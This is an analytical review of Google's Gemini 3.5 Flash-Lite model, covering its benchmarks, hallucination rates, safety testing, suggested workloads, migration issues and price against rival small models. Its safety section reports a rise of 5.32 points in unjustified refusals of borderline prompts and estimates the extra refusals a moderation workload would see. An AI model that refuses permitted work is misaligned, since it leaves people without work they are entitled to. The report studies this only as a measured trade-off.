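All-or-nothing scoring sharply lowers a weak model's score. GDP.pdf, the new index's test on long professional documents, has an average of almost 13 criteria per task, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. A model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 6% of tasks, while one with a 90% chance would pass about 26%. A model can therefore get most details right and still score close to zero, and a moderate improvement in accuracy can multiply its score.

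This also makes the change in scores from 36 against 25 to 12 against 6 hard to interpret. The new model's lead shrank from 11 points to six but grew in relative terms. Neither change shows that the gap in ability changed. 3.5 Flash-Lite still scores clearly higher than 3.1 Flash-Lite on both versions.

### Hallucinations

A model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

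hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often, even if it gives no more correct answers.

The biology test by Tariq and Guinan gives a rough estimate of 3.5 Flash-Lite's hallucination rate at low. Of the 64 questions it didn't get right, it declined 27. If its answers to the other 37 were all wrong, its hallucination rate by this definition was 58%. This may not reflect how well the model recognizes what it doesn't know, because it could have declined some biology questions for safety reasons.

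Return Signals compared the two generations on a narrower kind of hallucination. A program checked every product, price, stock level and link in the subagent's answers against the search results the subagent had received. Over the 13 catalog tasks at all three levels, the new model made two unsupported claims and the old one made eight. Six of the old model's eight came at the high level. At medium, the new model made one and the old model made none. The new model looks more dependable when it reasons at length, but the numbers are small, and checking answers against the source data is worthwhile with either model.

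### Safety and refusals

Google DeepMind's automated safety tests show fewer harmful answers and more unnecessary refusals. The figures are changes in percentage points from 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Measure | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations in text answers | −8.14 | Better |
| Policy violations across several languages | −0.92 | Slightly better |
| Policy violations in answers about images | 0 | None |
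| Tone of refusals | +3.04 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +5.32 | Worse |

Google attributes the extra refusals to greater caution on sensitive topics and calls the change slight. It doesn't publish the rates, so readers can't tell whether text violations fell from 10% to 2% or from 40% to 32%. Its staff reviewed flagged answers by hand and concluded that nearly all the losses were false alarms or not egregious.

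The increase in refusals applies to borderline prompts, so it should hardly affect someone who processes receipts, but it could matter to a company that screens abusive posts. If 1% of a million posts were as sensitive as Google's test prompts, an increase of 5.32 percentage points would mean about 530 more refusals.

Specialists outside the development team also tried to provoke harmful answers. Google reports that the model met the company's child-safety requirements for launch and did at least as well as 3.1 Flash-Lite on content policies generally.

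To assess the most severe risks, Google relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time, rather than Flash-Lite itself. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google found that Pro reached none of them. It judged that Flash-Lite was unlikely to reach them either, because it had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas compared with Pro.

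This inference assumes that Flash-Lite is no more capable than Pro in the areas that matter. General tests support that assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 on the June version of the Intelligence Index, against Flash-Lite's 36 in July, and it solved 62.9% of the problems set by Deveci and colleagues at the high setting, against 35.1% for Flash-Lite. But the new model improved most at coding and using a computer, which are also useful in cyberattacks, so a direct test of cyberattack ability would have been better evidence than general tests.

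## The high-volume work it is meant for

Google recommends 3.5 Flash-Lite for jobs as different as labeling messages with one word and writing code under a larger model's direction. Output speed, the figure Google advertises most, matters for translation and code but hardly at all for labels. For agents, getting each step right matters more than speed.

| Work | Typical request | What matters most | Thinking level |
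|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting stored messages, extracting data | Short input, very short output | Input price | Minimal |
| Routing live requests | Short input, one-word output | Delay before the first token | Minimal |
| Translation | Output about as long as the input | Output price, and output speed if someone is waiting | Minimal or low |
| Document processing | Long input, short output | Accuracy and input price | Minimal or low |
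| Agentic search | Several searches, one after another | Quality, and delay at every step | Medium |
| Subagent work | Many steps with tools | Quality | Medium or high |

Google Cloud gives the levels for classification, routing, extraction and subagents. The other rows follow the broader advice in Google's launch post, which recommends minimal or low for simple bulk work and higher levels for work with several steps.

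### Labels, routing and extraction

A phone company might use Flash-Lite to decide whether a customer who opens a chat needs billing, technical support or sales. The customer has to wait for that decision before the conversation can start, so the half-second delay before the first token matters and the output speed doesn't. If the company labels last year's chats overnight, no customer is waiting, so it can use Batch at half the price.

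Extraction produces a little more text. Google Cloud's example is output in JSON, a format that other programs can read, with named fields such as supplier, date and total. Google's developer page for the model lists "structured outputs" as a feature, which lets a developer fix the fields in advance. This guarantees the form of the answer but not its content, so the date field will contain a date, but it could be the delivery date instead of the invoice date. Simple checks can catch some of these errors, such as testing whether the items on an invoice add up to the total.

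In November, Google released a service that competes with Flash-Lite for part of this work. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes its decisions as fast and "calibrated". Calibrated normally means that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, so a company could send the doubtful cases to a person. A developer can submit up to 256,000 tokens of text, images, audio or video and ask up to 1,000 fixed-answer questions about them, according to *Google's Gemini Decisions API Handles Up to 1,000 Checks Per Request* (EconoTimes, 2026).

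A shop could send one product video and ask whether it shows a face, a logo or a price. Developers should probably test this service alongside Flash-Lite for labeling and routing. Extraction still needs a model that generates text, because a supplier's name or an invoice total can't be chosen from a short list of answers.

### Translation and long documents

A translation is about as long as the original, so both the speed and the price of output matter. A 1,000-word letter is roughly 1,500 tokens, which Flash-Lite would write in a little over four seconds. When input and output are the same length, output makes up almost 90% of the cost, so the translation costs 60% more than on 3.1 Flash-Lite.

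Document processing usually involves a lot of reading and little writing. Google's launch demonstrations included translating and summarizing receipts, and extracting product features from a large online shop's data. Google didn't publish an accuracy rate for either, and the new model scores only about one point higher than 3.1 Flash-Lite at reading charts. Companies that already process documents successfully with the older model therefore have little evidence that switching would help.

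Google Cloud accepts up to 3,000 files in one request, and a PDF can have up to 3,000 pages. Everything still has to fit in the context window, and the model's poor recall at a million tokens is a good reason not to fill it.

Sending a thousand receipts as separate requests is safer than sending them all in one. The model can't confuse one receipt with the next, and if a request fails, the company has to repeat only that one. The drawback is paying for the same instructions in every request, though caching makes them cheaper.

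Google Cloud allows only one audio file per request, so a call center with 5,000 recordings has to send 5,000 requests or combine some of the files. The developer page lists the Live API, Google's service for real-time conversation, as unsupported. Flash-Lite can summarize a phone call afterward, but a company that wants an AI to speak to the caller needs a different model.

### Search and subagents

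In agentic search, the model decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again if something is missing. To find which museums in Lyon are open on Monday evenings and allow dogs, it might search for opening hours, open three museums' pages, find that one is out of date and then search for the rules on dogs. Each step depends on the one before, so six steps of four seconds each take 24 seconds.

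Medium thinking is a more sensible starting point than minimal, even though it is slower. Google Cloud warns that at the minimal level the model may stop using its tools too soon. In the museum search, it might answer from the first page it finds. The answer could look complete, and the user would have no way of knowing that the model had skipped the second search.

Return Signals, the company with the shopping subagent, found some support for this warning in its catalog tests, where Flash-Lite did slightly better above the minimal level. But it found no such improvement in complete conversations, so the benefit may depend on how many steps the subagent handles itself.

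Quality matters most for subagents because another model builds on their work. By Google's own figures, 3.5 Flash-Lite does better at this kind of task than the older, larger Gemini 3 Flash, scoring 54.2% to 49.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and 74.0% to 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified. Google Cloud therefore recommends it as a replacement for 3 Flash on less complex work.

The newer 3.6 Flash is well ahead of both. It scored 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified, and 63.9% on the machine-learning tasks in MLE-Bench, where Flash-Lite scored 39.2%. Its GDPval-AA rating is 1421, against Flash-Lite's 1140, so the judges should prefer its work about 83% of the time. These gaps are a good reason to have 3.6 Flash plan a job and give Flash-Lite the simpler parts.

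### How one model directs 25 copies of another

Google used this arrangement for the 25 web designs in its launch demonstration. It didn't publish the instructions, the thinking levels or the time taken, but a job of this kind would go roughly as follows, with a bakery as an invented customer:

1. The bakery asks 3.6 Flash for 25 designs and supplies its name, opening hours and photos.
2. 3.6 Flash writes 25 short briefs. They contain the same facts but ask for different styles, such as a page with one large photo or a page laid out like a newspaper.
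3. The developer's program sends the 25 briefs to Flash-Lite at the same time, as separate requests.
4. Flash-Lite writes the code for each page without seeing the other 24.
5. The program tests whether each page loads, sends any broken ones back and shows the rest to the bakery.

If each page takes 4,000 tokens, Flash-Lite needs about 12 seconds to write one. Writing all 25 in turn would take five minutes, but writing them in parallel would still take only about 12 seconds if Google's servers can handle the load. 3.6 Flash would need about eight more seconds to write the briefs, at 100 tokens each.

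Running the requests in parallel accounts for most of the time saved. If 3.6 Flash also wrote the 25 pages in parallel, it would need only about two seconds longer than Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite mainly saves money, since 100,000 tokens of output cost 25 cents on Flash-Lite and 75 cents on 3.6 Flash. If 3.6 Flash then reads all the finished pages to check them, that adds 15 cents, which cancels almost a third of the saving. An ordinary program can test at almost no cost whether a page loads, but it can't judge whether the page looks good.

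Separate requests also give the model less text to read. A single agent writing the 25 pages one after another would normally reread all the earlier pages each time it started a new one. That would add 1.2 million input tokens, which would cost 36 cents on Flash-Lite without caching.

If 3.6 Flash copies the opening hours incorrectly into the briefs, all 25 pages will be wrong, whereas if Flash-Lite misinterprets one brief, the error affects only that page. Two pages may also come out almost the same, because Flash-Lite doesn't have access to what it wrote in the other requests and only the briefs make the designs different. Whoever checks the results is also more likely to miss a fault in 25 pages than in one.

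Web designs make an easy demonstration because the customer needs only one good page. If Flash-Lite gets each page right 95% of the time, the bakery can expect one or two bad designs out of 25 and can ignore them. If the 25 parts were instead sections of one program that all had to work together, the chance of getting every part right would be only 28%, or 78% at 99% accuracy per part. Flash-Lite is therefore better suited to jobs whose parts are independent, or whose errors are easy to detect, than to jobs where a single mistake ruins the result.

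### Moving from an older model

Developers who switch to 3.5 Flash-Lite may find that programs written for older Gemini models behave differently or stop working. Google Cloud lists these changes:

| In the old program | With 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|
| Custom temperature, top-K or top-P | The model ignores it |
| Custom frequency or presence penalty | The request fails with an error |
| Conversation that ends with a model turn | The request fails with an error |

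The ignored settings are easier to miss because the program keeps running. They all control how the model chooses its next token. Top-K limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-P limits it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. Google Cloud lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-K of 64 and a top-P of 0.95.

If the model gave the label "refund" a 90% probability for a complaint and "delivery" 10%, it would always choose "refund" at a temperature of zero. With the new defaults, assuming Google applies them in the usual way, it would choose "delivery" about one time in ten. If "refund" had a probability of 97%, top-P would exclude "delivery" and the model would always choose "refund". So labels should be consistent for clear messages but may vary for ambiguous ones.

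Asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the 10% to about 3% but triple the cost. It is probably better to clarify the instructions for the kinds of message that cause disagreement.

The penalties discourage the model from repeating words. A frequency penalty grows each time a token appears, while a presence penalty applies as soon as a token has appeared. Developers can fix the error by removing these settings, but should then check long outputs for repetition.

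The third change affects developers who write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, for example by ending a request with an opening brace in the model's turn so that the model continues in JSON. Structured outputs can replace this trick. The change applies to both interfaces for sending requests to Gemini models.

Developers whose 2.5 Flash requests now go to 3.5 Flash-Lite automatically should also check their programs for these settings, especially a temperature they set long ago and forgot.

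Computer use is probably built in, as Google announced at launch. Google's pages are inconsistent on this, though, so developers should test the tool before designing a product around it.

If the tool turns out to be unavailable, developers could build their own. Google's July developer page lists support for function calling, which lets a model request actions a developer has defined. A developer could define actions such as "click here" and "type this", send the model screenshots and have a program carry out its requests. That would take more work than using Google's tool.

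### Google Search and the Gemini app

Google also uses Flash-Lite in its own products. It didn't specify at launch which Google Search features would use the model. A fast, cheap model makes sense for Search, which handles an enormous number of requests from users who expect immediate answers.

On 9 October, Google made Flash-Lite the main model in the Gemini app for people without a subscription. Before then, they could also choose Flash.

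Google's help page lists the model for free users as "Flash-Lite", without a version number, but it was almost certainly 3.5. TechRadar's *If you're on the free or Plus tiers for Google AI* names 3.5 Flash-Lite as the model that free users would keep. The summary at the top of Mehta's article gives the version as 3.1, but the main text gives it as 3.5. The summary also mentions 3.1 Pro, so the two version numbers were probably mixed up.

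The restriction was also looser than the help page suggests. Free users could no longer switch models by hand but got an "Auto" setting that chooses a model for each prompt, as Li (2026) reported that day in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. According to the Japanese technology site HelenTech, Auto sends most prompts to Flash-Lite but may send those that need deep reasoning to Flash or Pro (*Gemini アプリ、無料ユーザーは「自動モード」のみに。回答の深さを選ぶ 3 段階も追加*, 2026).

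Free users can still choose a low, medium or high effort level, much like the thinking levels developers use. Higher effort uses up their allowance faster. Google bases the allowance on computing power and renews it every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

Google's help page gives no reason for the change. Two plausible motives are saving computing power, since the larger models need more of it, and selling subscriptions. *Az ingyenes Geminiben a Google kiveszi a kezedből az irányítást*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, argues that the motive is selling subscriptions, but acknowledges that Google hasn't said so. It also objects that people who deliberately switched between faster and more thorough models now have to leave that decision to Google's system.

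In Spain, Sanz complained in *¿Gemini te va peor?* (2026) that the free version was "much worse" and that people who don't pay would lose the best models. They do lose the ability to choose those models, but Auto can still use a larger model when it classifies a prompt as needing one. If a difficult question goes to Flash-Lite by mistake, the user can raise the effort level but can't select Flash.

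Free users' access improved again on 12 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows". Google announced that Hydrogen is available to everyone in the Gemini app and in Search (reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*). *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that free users get it only when the app selects it for their prompt. Flash-Lite presumably still answers many simpler prompts, but Google hasn't published the proportion.

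## Its place among other cheap models

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs less than the two rivals Google chose for its launch table, but more than most models in its price range. One model that cost less and scored higher had been on sale since April. Flash-Lite is still one of Google's cheapest models, though a temporary price cut has brought the larger Flash models much closer in price.

### The rivals Google chose

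On its product page, Google DeepMind compares Flash-Lite with GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Prices are per million tokens.

| | 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price | $0.30 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Output price | $2.50 | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | 54.4% | 39.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.0% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1140 | 1171 | 907 |
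| OSWorld-Verified | 74.0% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning, without tools | 74.5% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 72.2% | 42.7% | 35.3% |

Flash-Lite beats Haiku 4.5 on all six tests and costs half as much for output and less than a third as much for input. GPT-5.4 mini is a closer match: it is better at reading charts and working in a terminal, while Flash-Lite is far better at finding passages in long conversations. The other three results are nearly level. On GDPval-AA, for instance, GPT-5.4 mini leads by 31 points, which means judges would be expected to prefer its work about 54% of the time. Flash-Lite is the cheaper of the two, which gave developers choosing between them in July a good reason to pick it.

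But both rivals are in a more expensive class. Artificial Analysis groups proprietary models by a blended price that weights input and output tokens three to one. Flash-Lite's blended price is $0.85 per million tokens, near the top of the $0.15 to $1 class. GPT-5.4 mini's is $1.69 and Haiku 4.5's is $2.00.

Haiku 4.5 was nine months old but was still Anthropic's cheapest current model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, wrote that its price was relatively high even at release.

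GPT-5.4 mini is harder to justify as the OpenAI model for comparison, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Luna, its newest small model, earlier in July. Luna then cost $1 for input and $6 for output, according to Willison (2026), so Flash-Lite would still have looked cheap in comparison. But it would have looked less capable, since Luna scored 51 on the July Intelligence Index at its highest setting and Flash-Lite scored 36. Google may have finished its table before Luna came out.

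### Cheaper and better by the end of July

Nine days after Flash-Lite's release, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Luna then cost a third less than Flash-Lite for input and about half as much for output. It was even cheaper than 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Willison (2026) wrote that the cut "completely changes the landscape" for lower-priced models, and moved a live demonstration site from 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists analyzing documents and classifying customer messages among the uses the company expected to become affordable. These are also Flash-Lite's main uses.

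OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency. One group of improvements, mainly faster low-level code for its chips, had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%, far less than the 80% cut in price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to another cause, pressure from cheaper Chinese open models.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is one of those models. It cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, about half of Flash-Lite's input price and a ninth of its output price. The April version already had a score of 40 when Flash-Lite was released with a score of 36. On 31 July, DeepSeek released an improved version at the same price, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 50.

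These scores all come from the same version of the Intelligence Index, 4.1:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the price cut | 51 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the price cut | 51 | About $0.04 (estimate) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 31 July version | 50 | About $0.02 (estimate) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | $0.09 |

The $0.21 figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026). Luna's input and output prices both fell by 80%, and its cached price is a fixed share of its input price, so the cost of a task should have fallen by 80% too. The estimate for DeepSeek's model is based on Artificial Analysis's finding that it cost about 60% less per task than Luna after the cut.

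Ten days after it went on sale, Flash-Lite by these estimates cost twice as much per task as Luna and about five times as much as DeepSeek's model, and it scored at least 14 points lower than either.

DeepSeek's model accepts only text, though, so it can't process a photographed receipt or the audio of a phone call. It also had a high hallucination rate, 84% in Artificial Analysis's test, but that matters less for a job like labeling messages, where the answer is in the prompt.

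Customers can also download the model and run it themselves. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the license allows commercial use at no charge. A hospital could therefore keep patients' records on its own machines, which it can't do with Flash-Lite. Willison (2026), who thought the model might be the best value available at the time, gave the download size as 167 GB. Running a model that size takes expensive hardware, so a company with a modest workload would probably pay less with a hosted service.

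### The price class in November

By late November, Artificial Analysis was describing Flash-Lite as "particularly expensive" among models of similar price, and as one of the least intelligent. The medians for its class were:

| Measure | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Class median |
|---|---|---|
| Input price | $0.30 | $0.21 |
| Output price | $2.50 | $0.80 |
| Intelligence Index | 12 | 21 |
| Output tokens over the whole test set | 43.8 million | 109 million |
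| Time to first answer token | 4.38 s | 9.11 s |
| Time per task | 1.5 min | 6.5 min |

Any model priced near the top of its class will look expensive beside the median, so that comparison alone doesn't show it is overpriced. But the high price makes its score look worse, because a buyer would expect one of the more expensive models in a class to score above the median.

Competition grew much tougher after July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Meta released Muse Ember in November. All three cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, a third of Flash-Lite's input price and a fifth of its output price. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the new Haiku cost a tenth as much as the previous one and that Anthropic aimed it at summarizing, classification and customer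 support.

The next table uses results from 9 November, taken from Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), which reproduces Artificial Analysis's figures for several reasoning settings.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 |
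| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, max | 33 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | 28 | $0.15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 25 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 21 | $0.07 |

Flash-Lite isn't in the table because its score of 12 comes from a slightly later version of the index, with a revised terminal test. It can still be compared indirectly with Muse Ember, which is in the same price class, by measuring each model against the class median. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) recorded a median of 24 on 10 November, and Muse Ember scored 12 points above it. Flash-Lite scored nine points below the median later that month. A revision to one test is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

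Flash-Lite's cost of 69 cents per task also looks high for a model that produces so little output. The price of cached input probably explains much of this, since Artificial Analysis says cached input accounts for most of the cost in its agent tests. Cached input costs $0.03 per million tokens on Flash-Lite, 7.5 times the $0.004 on Muse Ember.

Flash-Lite still does well on speed. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked it third for time per task among the models displayed, behind GPT-6 Luna (0.5 minutes) and GPT-6.1 Terra (1.5 minutes), both at their low setting. The ranking seems to leave out some older models, since 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.8 minutes, would have placed second.

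Part of that speed may come from giving up early on hard tasks, but Flash-Lite also generates each token quickly. In one of Willison's tests, Haiku 5.5 at its max setting took five minutes and nine seconds to draw a pelican on a bicycle, writing 67,647 tokens. That is 219 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token. Artificial Analysis measured 327 for Flash-Lite in November, also including that wait. The comparison is rough because the Haiku figure comes from a single request.

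Long prompts also narrow the price gap. The three rivals charge more above a certain length, while Flash-Lite doesn't:

| Model | Higher price applies above | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Muse Ember | 200,000 tokens | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 272,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No surcharge | $0.30 | $2.50 |

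Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 is more expensive than Flash-Lite for input and costs the same for output. Above 200,000, Muse Ember is no longer cheaper than Flash-Lite for input. Luna is cheaper at any length it accepts. Few customers will notice these price changes, since about 90% of requests to the previous Haiku were no longer than 100,000 tokens.

Token prices from different companies are also not strictly comparable, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Willison found that Haiku 5.5 uses about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 for the same long prompt. A difference of that size would raise a price of $0.10 to $0.125, which is too small a change to offset a threefold difference in price.

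### Google's own range

At launch, 3.6 Flash cost five times as much as Flash-Lite for input and three times as much for output. By mid-August, Google had temporarily halved the prices of 3.6 Flash and the newer 3.7 Flash to $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, which are 2.5 and 1.5 times Flash-Lite's prices. The two Flash models' prices are due to return to $1.50 and $7.50 on 1 January 2027.

Google also halved the cached price, so the July cost per task of 3.6 Flash falls from 50 cents to about 25. A customer who moves up from Flash-Lite pays about 2.8 times as much per task for a score of 50 instead of 36. At the full price, the customer would pay 5.6 times as much.

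3.6 Flash is worth its higher price when failures are expensive enough. If an agent that operates a computer succeeds 74% of the time with Flash-Lite and 83% with 3.6 Flash, as on OSWorld-Verified, and an attempt costs 9 cents with Flash-Lite and 25 cents with 3.6 Flash, then 3.6 Flash is cheaper per success when a failure costs more than about $1.20. That is about two and a half minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. From January the threshold rises to about $3.30. The success rates and costs come from different tests, so these thresholds are only a guide.

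Until the end of the year, the discount can make 3.7 Flash, the better model, cheaper than Flash-Lite at the Standard price for customers who can wait a few minutes. On Flex, 3.7 Flash costs $0.375 for input and $1.875 for output, while Flash-Lite at the Standard price costs $0.30 and $2.50. The larger model is cheaper for any job with fewer than about eight input tokens per output token. A translation with equal input and output costs 20% less on it. Flash-Lite on Flex is cheaper still.

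Google's most recent Flash model, 3.8 Flash, has the same introductory price and end date, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. A new customer therefore wouldn't save money by choosing 3.6 or 3.7 instead.

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the cheapest general model in the Gemini 4 series, and it takes the place of Flash rather than Flash-Lite. Kavukcuoglu introduced it as fast and cost-efficient, but it costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, the same as 3.6 Flash at launch. Cached input costs $0.075 per million tokens, which is 5% of the input price instead of the usual 10%. From 12 January 2027, Google will also charge $1.875 per million tokens for writing to the cache.

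Gemini Decision 1 is a more direct competitor. It is the model behind the service that Choi and Yu announced on 11 November for questions with fixed answers. TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* (2026) gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. It can answer three kinds of question:

- yes or no, with a probability
- a choice between 2 and 255 options
- a rating on an ordered scale, with a probability for each level

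Google charges for the shared input once, however many questions the request contains. A call center could send a ten-minute recording and ask whether the customer threatened to cancel, which of 40 products the call was about and how polite the employee was. If Decision 1 counts audio the way Flash-Lite does, the recording would cost 0.19 cents, compared with 0.58 cents on Flash-Lite before any output.

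Google says the whole response takes 150 to 250 milliseconds, less than half of Flash-Lite's usual wait for a first token. That range applies to inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. This recording would be 19,200 tokens, so the call center would have to measure the delay itself.

By early December, Google had released 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models, but no newer Flash-Lite. Its Gemini 4 price list has nothing close to Flash-Lite's price. Artificial Analysis marks superseded models with a notice recommending the newer release, as in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, but had not put one on 3.5 Flash-Lite.

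### Which buyers should choose something else

The table shows what two earlier examples would cost on each model: a million messages with 500 input and 20 output tokens each, and the 20-step agent task with caching. The costs are calculated as if every model used the same number of tokens and wrote no reasoning for the messages. The cached price for GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 is calculated from Artificial Analysis's statement that Muse Ember's cached price is 60% lower than theirs.

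| Model | Cached input, per million | A million messages | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | Not stated | $50 | Not suitable |
| Muse Ember | $0.004 | $60 | 1.1 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $60 | 1.4 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $60 plus reasoning | 1.4 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 31 July version | $0.0028 | $76 | 1.0 cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.03 | $200 | 5.1 cents |
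| Gemini 3.7 Flash, until 31 December | $0.075 | $450 | 10.3 cents |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $0.075 | $900 | 17.2 cents |

Decision 1 is worth trying before Flash-Lite for sorting messages, screening posts or routing requests, because it costs a quarter as much. Google Cloud customers may have to wait, because support there was still "coming soon" at launch.

GPT-6 Luna is the obvious alternative to Flash-Lite for labeling when the job also needs some free text, such as a short reason for each label. Haiku 5.5 is less suitable because developers can't turn its reasoning off. It could still be cheaper than Flash-Lite at a low reasoning setting, because it would have to write about 280 reasoning tokens per message to cost as much.

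Muse Ember has the best combination of score and cost for agents in the November results. It answered 21.1% of Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, but it declined to answer 64%, and its hallucination rate was half that of Haiku 5.5. That makes it a sensible choice for an agent that can look facts up, but a poor one for answering from memory. Haiku 5.5 did better at changes to real software projects, scoring 34.9% on FrontierCode 2.0 against Ember's 27.2%.

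Organizations that must keep their data on their own machines need an open model. DeepSeek V4 Flash suits them if they work only with text. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, cost 60 cents per task in November, more than four times as much as Muse Ember, so low token prices don't guarantee a low bill with DeepSeek either.

Customers whose agents fail too often on Flash-Lite should try 3.8 Flash while the discount lasts, and recalculate the cost at the January price before relying on that model.

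Flash-Lite is still a reasonable choice for people who need text written about long recordings or videos, since DeepSeek's model can't accept them and Decision 1 can't write a summary. It also suits people who want short waits on long prompts without a surcharge. A company that already uses Gemini may find that rewriting and retesting its prompts costs more than switching would save. At a million messages a month, moving from Flash-Lite to GPT-6 Luna saves $140, which pays for less than five hours of work at $30 an hour. At a hundred million messages a month, the move saves $14,000.
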